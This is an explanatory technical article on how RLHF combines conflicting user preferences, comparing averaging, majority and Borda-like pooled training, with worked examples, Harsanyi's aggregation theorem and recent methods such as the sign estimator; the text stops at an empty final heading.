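# Combining conflicting user preferences in one AI model by average, median or personalisation

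## Users who disagree and the model they share

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model that many people use at once, and they want different things from it. When asking whether to accept a job offer, one person wants a blunt two-line verdict and another wants a page of considerations with the risks spelled out. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, others would want a secular one about healing taking time, and a reply that tries to do both may suit nobody very well.

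When users disagree, the developer has roughly three options. It can train the model towards the average of what users want, train it towards the median user or the majority's choice, or make the model's behaviour depend on which user it is serving, which is called personalisation. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, applies directly to the choice between averages and majorities. The ordinary training method combines people's preferences in a particular way even if the developer never considers how they should be combined.

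### From comparisons to a trained model

Most of what a developer knows about preferences comes from pairwise comparisons. An annotator, often a paid worker, sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. People are much better at this than at writing rules for good behaviour, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), therefore starts with these comparisons.

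After collecting comparisons, the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any response a score. Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a response has a utility u for some person, meaning a number for how good it is, where differences between numbers show strength of preference. Then the chance that the person prefers response A to response B is

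P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

The probability that a user prefers one response to another depends only on the difference in u between them. It is 50% when the two are equally good, 73% when the first is better by 1, and 95% when it is better by 3. In training, the reward model's score r replaces u. Each recorded comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))), which is small when the winner already scores much higher and large when the loser scores higher. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty.

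The last step changes the language model itself, which is treated as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The developer trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its original probabilities. If this optimisation worked perfectly, each response's new probability would be proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

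A small example shows how much β can affect the result. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour a short reply over a long one, and the starting model produces each equally often. The two fitted scores then differ by about 0.41. The trained model gives the short reply 60% of the time with β at 1, and 98% of the time with β at 10. In the second case, the 40% of annotators who wanted long replies almost never get one, even if nobody chose that outcome.

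The Bradley–Terry formula describes one person. Developers usually apply it to a crowd, by fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. That practice, pooled training, treats the crowd as a single hesitant judge. A 60:40 split might come from three people who always want short replies and two who always want long ones, or from five people who all lean slightly towards short. The fitted scores are the same in both cases. (In the idealised case those scores rank responses by how often they win against randomly drawn alternatives, which is a voting rule called the Borda count and not an average of utilities.)

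### Two groups of five users

In this example, answer length runs from 0 (a single word) to 10 (a long essay), and a user's ideal point is the length they like best. Group A has five users with ideal points 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, so most want fairly short answers and one wants an essay. Group B has ideal points 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9, which form two camps with nobody in between.

The mean ideal point in group A is 4 and the median, the middle value, is 3. In group B the mean is 4.2 and the median is 1. The best length for a group depends on how a user's dissatisfaction grows as the answer moves away from their ideal point. The table gives the sum of the users' squared distances, then the sum of their unsquared distances.

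| | Length chosen | Total squared distance | Total absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, mean | 4 | 50 | 12 |
| Group A, median | 3 | 55 | 11 |
| Group B, mean | 4.2 | 76.8 | 19.2 |
| Group B, median | 1 | 128 | 16 |

The mean always gives the smallest total squared distance, and the median always gives the smallest total absolute distance. In group A, moving the length from 3 to 4 puts the three users who want 3 or less one step further away and the other two one step closer, so the total absolute distance rises by one. The total squared distance falls, because the squared distance for the user at 10 drops from 49 to 36, and this drop of 13 outweighs the combined rise of 9 for the three users who want 3 or less.

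Maximising average utility can favour either the mean or the median ideal point, depending on how a user's utility falls with distance from their ideal. The mean wins if utility falls with the square of the distance, and the median wins if it falls in a straight line. Utility could also stop falling once an answer is 2 steps from a user's ideal, because the user already finds it useless. In group B, a length of 1 would then leave two users with the full loss of 2, for a total of 4. The mean, 4.2, would leave all five with the full loss, for a total of 10, which is the highest possible total for any length on the scale.

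Comparisons may not be enough to determine how fast a user's dissatisfaction grows as a response's length moves away from the one they prefer. A user who reliably picks the nearer of two lengths makes the same choices whether dissatisfaction grows in proportion to the distance or to its square.

### What "the average" is an average of

This subject is confusing partly because a developer can combine at least four different kinds of thing. Group B separates them well.

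The simplest approach is to have the five users vote on pairs of lengths. Length 1 beats every greater length by three votes to two and every shorter one by five to none, so majority rule picks it. The votes show which length in each pair a person prefers, but not how strongly.

Utilities do record how much people care, and averaging them gives 4.2, or 1, or something else, depending on the curve.

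A developer can also combine descriptions of users, such as their ideal points or their reward parameters, which are the weights a person puts on features of a response such as its length or warmth. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) works with the case where everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same features and only the weights differ. Averaging the weights then gives the same result as averaging the utilities, because the average of several weighted sums is the weighted sum with the average weights. The features can include terms such as the square of the length, so this case also covers users whose ideal point is in the middle of the scale.

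Averaging users' ideal points differs from averaging their weights, because an ideal point doesn't include how strongly a user cares about it. Suppose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from the ideal point, and the two users at 9 in group B care three times as much about length as the others do. Their weights are then three times as large, and the averaged weights give a best length of about 6.3, while the average of the ideal points is still 4.2.

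Finally, a developer can mix outputs instead of combining preferences. The assistant might answer at length 1 three-fifths of the time and at length 9 two-fifths of the time. Its average length is 4.2, the same as if the developer had averaged the ideal points, but no user ever receives an answer of that length. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a rule of this kind, which draws one user at random for each query and answers as that user would want. They prove that a single model that varies its answers can give every user the same expected benefit as this rule, or come arbitrarily close, so the developer does not need a separate model for each person.

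With the same five users, an assistant "trained on what the average user wants" could therefore write at length 1, 4.2 or 6.3, or switch between 1 and 9.

### How often people disagree

None of this would matter much if people mostly wanted the same responses, but for a long time researchers lacked the data to tell whether they do. Anthropic's widely used HH dataset, for example, has one annotator per prompt, so researchers cannot see whether a second annotator would have chosen differently. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built the Community Alignment dataset partly to fix this. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. The researchers told annotators to go by their own opinion, not by what the company might value.

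Whether disagreement shows up in preference data depends as much on the candidate responses as on the annotators. A model asked the same question four times tends to give four versions of one answer, and people cannot express a disagreement over options they are not shown. Zhang and colleagues therefore instructed the model to write several responses at once and make them represent diverse values.

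Their clearest figures on disagreement come from a separate survey of 15,000 people, 3,000 in each of the five countries. The polling firm YouGov recruited the participants to be nationally representative. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and picked a favourite from four responses to each. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model. The researchers selected the other three to express different values, for instance traditional, secular and balanced. Participants chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India.

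Even in the country where the default did best, nearly four choices in ten went to another response. If the default's share were 61% on every prompt, two random Americans would pick different favourites about half the time. The true rate is probably somewhat lower, since some prompts must divide people less than others. The researchers also picked these responses to bring out differences, so two ordinary samples from one model would divide people less.

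Country explains little of this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues placed each participant on two scales that sociologists use to compare cultures, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. Scores varied widely within each country and the five countries looked much alike, so a separate model for each country would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. They also placed 21 models available in 2025 on the same scales. The models' English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends and matched only 41% of people's scores. Users would probably find the models better than that figure suggests, because the scores leave out every case in which a participant preferred the default answer.

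### Disagreement and inconsistency

Some apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals judging inconsistently. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much" better and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better, not far above the 50% expected by chance. With only ten participants, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

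The 68% figure is still a useful baseline. Someone who repeats a choice 68% of the time behaves like someone who picks their preferred response four times in five. Two people with identical tastes who each choose that unreliably will contradict each other in 32% of comparisons, so only disagreement above that level is evidence that people want different things.

By this standard, the spread in Zhang and colleagues' survey is weaker evidence than it first appears. An American participant saw about 14 prompts that bore on the two value scales, and only five or six remain after dropping choices of the default answer. With so few, a person choosing at random would often land far from the centre. The Community Alignment dataset has more data per person, with a median of 67 comparisons per annotator. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted separate weights for 2,387 of those annotators and found differences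 in the direction of their preferences, with some wanting more of a feature and others wanting less. In data on kidney allocation and food donation, by contrast, people mostly differed in how strongly they felt. Differences in direction are the ones that put users in conflict over a shared model, and these results are better evidence than the survey that such differences are real.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that inconsistency in people's answers is often more than noise that would average out with more data. They distinguish genuine preferences from answers people give without having an opinion, preferences people form on the spot from whatever seems salient, and answers that reflect faults in the question. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful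 flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random error would mostly have cancelled out. But if inconsistent annotators also tend to hold different views, some of that shift comes from losing those views.

Asking annotators the same question twice does not show whether they interpret it the same way. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will answer consistently from one week to the next, but their disagreement is about the meaning of the word. In such cases, Ghafouri and colleagues would have the developer rewrite the question, and use personalisation only for differences that remain once the question is clear.

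Unreliable answers also affect the mean and the median differently. Suppose the user in group A who asked for length 10 really wanted 5 and answered carelessly. Correcting that answer lowers the mean from 4 to 3 and leaves the median at 3. Deliberately exaggerating from 5 to 10 would have raised the mean by the same amount. In group B, the median is more sensitive. If one of the three users who asked for 1 wavers and asks for 9, the mean rises from 4.2 to 5.8, while the median jumps from 1 to 9.

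## Averaging users' utilities

Pooled training produces a Borda count rather than an average, so a developer who wants to maximise average utility has to keep track of who made each comparison. The developer then estimates a reward function for each user, puts the functions on a common scale, takes their mean (weighted if some users should count for more), and trains the policy to score highly on that mean.

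Suppose users 1 and 2 score response X at 6 and response Y at 5, while user 3 scores X at 0 and Y at 9. The mean is 4 for X and 6.33 for Y, so the developer trains the model towards Y even though two of the three users prefer X. If the original model produces X and Y equally often and β is 1, the trained model produces Y 91% of the time.

### Estimating and combining the reward functions

Even the Community Alignment dataset has a median of only 67 comparisons per annotator, far too few to train a separate reward model for each person. Park and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, avoid this problem by learning one set of features from everyone's comparisons and estimating only a few weights for each user. Some of the errors in those weights cancel out when averaged over many users, so averaging needs less data per person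 than personalisation does.

The overall size of a user's rewards is harder to get right. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it depends entirely on how consistently the user chooses. Someone who picks their preferred response four times in five gets a gap of 1.4 between the two responses, and someone who picks it 99 times in 100 gets a gap of 4.6. The second user counts for over three times as much in the average, but may only be reading more carefully. A user who picks the same response every time has no finite estimate, because a larger gap always fits the data slightly better. The developer has to impose a limit, and that limit determines how much the most consistent users count.

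Once they have rewards r₁ to r_N for a response from N users, Park and colleagues combine them with a formula that has one adjustable number, α:

combined reward = (1/α) × log( (exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N)) / N )

The result approaches the ordinary mean as α approaches 0, and the lowest reward as α falls towards minus infinity. In that limit, the developer judges each response by the user who likes it least. With α at −1, X scores 1.1 and Y scores 5.4 in the example, already close to their lowest scores of 0 and 5.

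The formula satisfies six axioms, one of which says that adding the same constant to everyone's rewards must not change the ranking. Within this family, only the mean also keeps its ranking when the constants differ between users. This is an advantage because comparisons reveal only the differences between a user's rewards, so the developer could add 10 to both of user 3's scores without contradicting any data. The mean would still favour Y by 2.33, but the minimum would switch from Y to X, because the lowest scores would now be 6 for X and 5 for Y.

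Users who know that a developer is averaging their scores have a reason to exaggerate. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows that when a developer combines several groups' reward models to maximise welfare, groups can usually gain by misreporting unless they face payments. Park and colleagues propose charges modelled on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, under which each person pays an amount equal to the loss their report causes the others. In the example, user 3's report switches the choice from X to Y, and users 1 and 2 lose one point each, so user 3 pays 2. If user 3 really preferred Y by only 1 point, claiming 9 would gain them 1 point but incur a charge of 2.

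Charges of this kind don't stop users from colluding. If users 1 and 2 both claimed to score X at 20, X would win by 40 to 19, and neither would pay anything because X would still have won if either one had been left out. A chatbot company also seems unlikely to charge people for stating their preferences.

Park and colleagues' paper gives only sample outputs for the combined models, so it does not measure whether users end up better off. There is a little evidence from earlier work by Bakker and colleagues, who combined individuals' predicted preferences using the sum, the product and the minimum. According to *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), all three improved on a model that ignored individual preferences.

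Wojtowicz and colleagues have since proved a guarantee for the training step when utilities are weighted sums of shared features. A model that uses the averaged weights favours the right responses but sometimes picks worse ones. Multiplying all the weights by a number ν brings it closer to the highest possible average utility. The model then loses at most 2 × exp(−νm) of the possible gain over random choice, where m is the smallest non-zero gap in average utility between two available responses. If m is 0.5, multiplying by 10 guarantees a loss below 1.4%.

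### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The best-known argument for the sum over other ways of combining utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published his aggregation theorem in 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A policy is a lottery over responses. Applied to a developer who ranks policies on everyone's behalf, the theorem has three premises:

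1. Each user ranks lotteries as expected utility theory requires. The user can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive. Mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which is better, and no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another.
2. The developer's ranking meets the same requirements.
3. If every user finds one lottery at least as good as another, the developer ranks it at least as high, and strictly higher if some user prefers it. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

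The developer's ranking must therefore match a weighted sum of the users' utilities. Here a user's utilities are numbers whose probability-weighted average reproduces that user's ranking of lotteries.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof using two people and some fruit, and the central step also applies to an assistant. Suppose one response suits both of two users, one suits neither, one suits only user 1 and one suits only user 2. A coin flip between "both" and "neither" gives each user a 50% chance of a suitable response. So does a coin flip between "only 1" and "only 2". Each user is therefore indifferent between the two flips, and by the third premise the developer must be too. So the values of "both" and "neither" add up to the same total as those of "only 1" and "only 2". If "neither" is worth 0, the value of suiting both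 users equals the value of suiting only user 1 plus the value of suiting only user 2.

This sum gives no bonus when users do equally well. A coin flip between "both" and "neither" always leaves the two users equal, while the other flip always leaves one ahead. Someone who values equality for its own sake would prefer the first flip and reject the third premise. Harsanyi's defenders can answer that the first flip gives neither user a better chance, so the developer would be pursuing equality for nobody's benefit. Small exceptions to the premise also change the result very little. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a developer who nearly satisfies the Pareto principle ends up with nearly a weighted sum.

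The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. If suiting only user 1 is as good as suiting only user 2, expected utility theory implies that a coin flip between them is no better than suiting user 1 every time. Most people would say the flip is fairer. One reply is to count unfair treatment as part of the outcome, which makes "user 1 every time" worse. The theorem then still holds, but the utilities must include how users feel about the developer's treatment of them, which comparisons between two responses do not record.

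The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes. The assumption is harmless when the lottery is the model's own random choice between responses, since the developer can compute those probabilities, but it is a limitation when users disagree about consequences, such as whether a recommended diet will work.

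Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics of Harsanyi's theorem but disagreed with him about what it proves. Utilities that come from choices between lotteries may reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as how well off they are. Suppose a cautious person's utility is the square root of their well-being. Two such people with a well-being of 5 each have a total utility of 4.5, while one at 10 and one at 0 have a total of 3.2, although total well-being is the same in both cases. The theorem would then support giving extra weight to the worse off instead of maximising total well-being.

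Two replies try to link utility to well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, start with an observer who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total well-being. They prove that if this observer can extend the ranking to lotteries without breaking Harsanyi's premises, the well-being numbers must be lottery-based utilities. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, argues that words such as "well-being" never referred to one precise scale. On this view, Harsanyi offered a reasonable way to make a vague quantity exact, rather than confusing two different quantities.

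AI developers face a more practical version of the same problem. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to aim RLHF at the sum of users' utilities. But reward models get their scale from how consistently people choose between two responses, whereas the theorem uses utilities measured by choices between lotteries. A developer who averages Bradley–Terry rewards can rely on the theorem only if the two scales agree, and there is no obvious reason they should.

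### Whose points are worth more

A developer who accepts all three premises must still choose the weights. Utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying user 3's numbers by ten and dividing user 3's weight by ten changes nothing. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) examine what the original theorem leaves open and what is needed to settle it. The Pareto principle in the list above makes every weight positive, whereas a weaker version that covers only cases where everyone is indifferent would allow negative weights. The weights are unique only if, for each user, there is a pair of lotteries between which that user has a preference and everyone else is indifferent. Equal weights require a further condition, that swapping two users' utility numbers leaves the ranking unchanged, and this makes sense only if one user's numbers are already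 comparable with another's.

A simple way to put users on a common scale is to rescale each user's scores to run from 0 to 1. In the example, users 1 and 2 then give X a score of 1 and Y a score of 0, and user 3 does the opposite. The mean becomes 0.67 for X and 0.33 for Y, so the developer now picks X. Rescaling has removed the difference between a 1-point preference and a 9-point preference. With only two responses, it always turns the average into a majority vote.

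With more responses, the result depends on which ones the developer includes. Suppose we add a response Z that all three users score at 0. On the rescaled scores, users 1 and 2 now give Y 0.83 instead of 0, and the means are 0.67 for X and 0.89 for Y. Adding a response nobody wants switches the choice back to Y. Fixing the set of responses in advance would stop the choice from changing this way, but somebody would still have to pick the set.

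Harsanyi thought people were too pessimistic about comparing different people's utilities. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), he gives the example of choosing which friend should get a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, partly by judging who would enjoy it most. Adding utilities requires comparing only users' gains and losses, so their scores need a common unit but not a common zero. Ranking by the worst-off user requires comparing how well off people are overall. Harsanyi admitted that comparison may sometimes be impossible, for instance when a group claims to love a kind of abstract art that the observer doesn't enjoy.

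Economists have proposed more definite units. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, uses the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that if these increments count equally for everyone, a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement. A developer could also ask how long users would wait for a better answer, but a minute is worth more to some people than to others. Each of these methods gives some users extra influence, whether for being sensitive, patient or consistent, so choosing a scale partly means deciding whose preferences should count for more.

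### When the compromise satisfies nobody

The option with the highest average utility can differ from the average of users' ideal points. In group B, three users want a length of 1 and two want 9, so the mean ideal point is 4.2. If users accept only lengths within 2 of their ideal, 4.2 satisfies nobody. A developer maximising average utility would instead choose a length between 0 and 3, which satisfies three of the five users.

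The developer can still end up at 4.2 by accident if a reward model gets all five ideal points right but wrongly assumes that everyone's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from their ideal. According to the model's scores, 4.2 would then have the highest average utility, even though that length satisfies nobody.

Asking users about lotteries can reveal the true shape of their utility functions. For example, a user whose ideal length is 1 could be asked to choose between a model that always writes at length 4.2 and one that writes at length 1 with 60% probability and at length 9 otherwise. Both models have the same average length.

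| How dissatisfaction grows | Always 4.2 | 60% at 1, 40% at 9 | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square of the distance | 10.24 | 25.6 on average | Always 4.2 |
| In proportion to distance | 3.2 | 3.2 on average | Indifferent |
| 0 within 2 points, otherwise 1 | 1 | 0.4 on average | The mixture |

If each of the five users is satisfied only by answers within 2 points of their preferred length, they all prefer the mixture to always writing at length 4.2, so Harsanyi's third premise rules out 4.2. The mixture satisfies 52% of users on average. Always writing at length 1 satisfies 60%, so it has the highest average utility, but the two users who want long answers never get one.

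### What averaging gains and what it costs

The case for averaging is that it gives strong preferences more weight than weak ones. In the example with X and Y, users 1 and 2 give up one point each so that user 3 can gain nine. They may get these points back on other prompts. If there are three prompts and each user has the strong preference on one of them, following the majority gives every user 6 + 6 + 0 = 12 points, and following the average gives every user 5 + 5 + 9 = 19. All three are better off, and multiplying any user's two totals by a positive constant would not change this.

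This only works if the strong preferences are spread across users. Averaging can also impose a large loss on one person so that many others gain a little. With nine users like user 1 and one like user 3, X and Y tie at 54 points. Adding a tenth user like user 1 tips the choice to X, and user 3 then loses nine points so that ten people can gain one each. Averaging sets no limit on such a loss, which is why some methods add a guaranteed minimum.

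A developer can soften this by transforming the scores before averaging them. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) does this because a plain average can treat one terrible score and several mildly low ones as equivalent. Its scores measure qualities of a response, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but the same arithmetic applies to users. Taking square roots in the example with eleven users gives totals of 24.5 for X and 25.4 for Y, so Y wins again.

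However, the transformation can lead the developer to reject a model that every user prefers. Suppose all users assign a utility of 10 to an excellent answer, 4 to a mediocre one and 0 to a useless one. They would all prefer a model that is excellent half the time and useless half the time, with an expected utility of 5, to one that is always mediocre. But a developer who averages square roots would choose the mediocre model, because it scores 2 and the other scores 1.6. This is a strong argument against transforming the scores if they really are lottery-based utilities. It is much weaker if they are Bradley–Terry estimates, because nobody knows whether users would take that gamble.

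Averages are also vulnerable to extreme scores, whether from estimation errors or deliberate exaggeration. With 100 users like user 1 and one like user 3, X beats Y by 600 points to 509. Raising user 3's score for Y from 9 to 101 would make Y win. Capping scores at 10 prevents this, but it also prevents a user who really has that much at stake from outweighing a hundred users with a slight preference.

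## What training on pooled comparisons computes

A few users with strong preferences can have a lot of influence on an average, but they have much less in pooled training. *The Sign Estimator* illustrates this with two types of user. Suppose a developer is deciding whether an assistant should put jokes in its answers. If 70% of users gain 1 from the jokes and 30% lose 10, users lose 2.3 on average.

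Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who gains 1 from jokes picks the answer with jokes 73% of the time, and a user who loses 10 almost never does. Answers with jokes therefore win 0.7 × 73%, or about 51%, of comparisons, and the reward model scores them 0.05 higher than plain answers. If the model starts out including jokes half the time and β is 1, it includes them 51% of the time after training, as if it followed a randomly chosen annotator. With β at 100, it includes them 99% of the time. Raising the loss from 10 to 1,000 would change none of these figures, because the 30% of users who dislike jokes already reject them almost every time.

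Pooled training can give a higher reward to the response that fewer users prefer. In the earlier example, users 1 and 2 prefer response X by 1 point and user 3 prefers Y by 9. If all three choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, X wins only 48.7% of comparisons, because users 1 and 2 often pick Y by mistake. Y therefore gets the higher reward, as it would under averaging, but its lead is 0.05 instead of 2.33.

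### Why rewards follow the Borda count

Suppose a developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt, draws the two responses in each comparison independently, and uses a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score. Let P(y, z) be the share of comparisons with z that y wins. The average training penalty for this pair is

P(y, z) × log(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z)))) + P(z, y) × log(1 + exp(−(r(z) − r(y))))

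Raising r(y) slightly changes the penalty at a rate of σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y, z). Here σ(t) stands for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so the first term is the win rate that the scores predict and the second is the actual win rate. When the total penalty is at its minimum, these differences cancel out across all of y's opponents:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z)

The right-hand side is y's Borda score, the share of comparisons it wins against randomly drawn alternatives. (Both averages count y as winning 50% of comparisons against itself.) The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response y, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

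Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and credit Anderson and colleagues with stating its link to Borda in nearly its present form in 2009. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved this link for reward models trained on data with "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, such as who the annotator was. They note that Rajkumar and Agarwal had explored similar results in 2014. The theorem depends on keeping the actual vote shares. Some developers replace them with the majority's choice before training, which produces a different voting rule.

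If users always choose the response they prefer, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in their personal rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions assistant whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Leaving it out spares them a small inconvenience but may deprive a low-income student of the information they need to afford college. Both effects can count as a difference of one place in a percentile ranking.

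Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches average utility if users' deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, apart from some unusual distributions. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition because opinions vary much more about the grant information than about most other content.

No analysis of the same data can solve the problem in general. Jokes would also win 51% of comparisons if every user gained 0.05 from them. The average would then be a gain of 0.05 instead of a loss of 2.3, but the anonymous comparisons would look the same. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data, any method's estimate of the average rewards can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount.

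### Pooling two standards of judgement

Siththaranjan and colleagues used Anthropic's HH dataset to test the effect of hidden context. Some annotators of that dataset chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together, without recording which standard applied. On jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer, the model trained on helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of prompts. The figure was 4% for the model trained on harmlessness data and 25% for the model trained on both.

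The researchers also trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response. A wide range suggests the people who judged the response disagreed or applied different standards. Scoring responses by the bottom 1% of their range reduced the jailbreak rate to 13% in the better of two versions. That version picked the more helpful response 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model trained on the combined data.

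This is evidence that pooling can hide a conflict, and that a developer can detect the conflict without knowing who the annotators were. However, the conflict was between two sets of instructions, which probably divide annotators more sharply than their personal tastes do. Avoiding responses that some annotators dislike also makes sense for dangerous requests, but would make less sense for jokes.

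### How near-duplicates change the winner

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with. Suppose ten users want a wedding toast, and the candidates are a funny toast, a sentimental one and a poem. Six users rank them funny, sentimental, poem. Three rank them sentimental, poem, funny, and one ranks them poem, funny, sentimental. All ten always choose the response they prefer. The developer then adds a second poem that differs from the first by a few words, and users split evenly between the two poems.

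| | Borda score with one poem | Borda score with two poems |
|---|---|---|
| Funny toast | 65% | 63% |
| Sentimental toast | 60% | 70% |
| Each poem | 25% | 33% |

The sentimental toast now wins, although nobody has changed their mind. It beats a poem in nine comparisons out of ten, while the funny toast beats a poem in only six, so adding a second poem helps the sentimental toast more.

Users can exploit this too. If two of the six who like the funny toast best claimed to prefer the poems to the sentimental toast, the sentimental toast would fall to 57% and the funny one would win again. In pooled training, users can therefore benefit from ranking a strong rival to their favorite below a response that has little chance of winning.

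Near-duplicates are common when a language model writes the candidates. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in space and weight it by the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. They then weight each comparison in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights. If each poem gets half the weight that the original poem had, the funny toast returns to 65% and the sentimental toast to 60%.

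Near-duplicate responses provably have little effect on rewards under this method. In a test with one prompt and language models as annotators, adding near-duplicates also changed the method's rewards much less than it changed the rewards from standard training. The developer still has to decide which responses count as similar. A measure based on vocabulary might treat "take the job" and "don't take the job" as near-duplicates.

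### How strong preferences lose influence

*The Sign Estimator* models each user's utility as a weighted sum of features. It shows that if the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed, pooled training learns feature weights that point in the same direction as a weighted average of the users' own. Each user counts in that average in proportion to the variance of their choices, p(1 − p), averaged over comparisons, where p is the probability of picking the first response. The variance is 0.25 for someone choosing at random, 0.16 for someone who picks their preferred response four times in five, and 0.01 for someone who picks it 99 times in 100.

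As a user's preferences grow stronger, their influence on pooled training approaches a ceiling. This is because influence is the user's variance multiplied by the size of their preferences, and the variance shrinks at about the same rate as the preferences grow. The paper therefore overstates the effect when it concludes that pooled training ignores the most decided users in the limit. Under these assumptions, someone with preferences ten times as strong as a typical user's (whose utility gaps have a standard deviation of 1) has about 1.9 times as much influence, compared with ten times as much in a true average.

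This is a defect if some users choose more consistently because they care more, since pooled training then gives their preferences too little weight. If they are only reading more carefully, the ceiling partly corrects for the extra influence that averaging would give them.

### Replacing the loss function

The sign estimator fits the reward model to pooled data without the Bradley–Terry penalty. The developer chooses scores that put the annotator's preferred response first in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of how far apart the two scores are. A count of errors is hard to minimise directly, so the researchers approximate it with a smooth curve that they make steeper during training.

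The sign estimator relies on symmetry. For every type of user whose utilities differ from the average, there must be an equally common type whose utilities differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. These differences cancel out, so two responses with the same average utility each win half the time, and a response with a higher average wins more than half. The sign estimator therefore recovers the ranking by average utility from the majority's choice in each pair. Standard training can still get this ranking wrong under the same assumption.

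The joke example is not symmetric. The average is a loss of 2.3 points, with 70% of users 3.3 points above it and 30% 7.7 points below it. Jokes still win 51% of comparisons, so the sign estimator would choose them too. It doesn't fix the example the paper uses to show what is wrong with standard training.

It did better in a simulation with 200 personas, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 survey questions. The researchers used the language model GPT-4o-mini to estimate how likely each persona was to prefer one response over the other in 43,834 pairs. They fitted a set of weights to each persona and treated the average of these weights as the truth. After about 200,000 simulated comparisons, they measured the angle between that average and each method's estimate, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relationship.

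| | Standard training | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle from the true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | 12% | 8% |

If responses differed equally in every direction, an error of 63° would make the standard model misrank 35% of pairs, which is more than it actually does. Most of its error must therefore be in directions in which real responses rarely differ, so the drop from 12% to 8% is a better guide than the angle to what users would notice.

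The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, which suggests that the method can tolerate some asymmetry. The method also beat one that sorts annotators into two, three or five groups and fits a reward model to each. But the "true" preferences were estimates from a language model, and the personas were fairly similar. On average, two personas differed by only 10 percentage points in how likely they were to prefer a response. The gains were larger when the researchers exaggerated the differences.

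*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) extends the idea of replacing the loss function by constructing losses whose best-fitting rewards correspond to other classical voting rules. A developer can therefore change how a reward model combines people's preferences without collecting new data, but no loss can recover information missing from the comparisons.

### How much average utility can be lost

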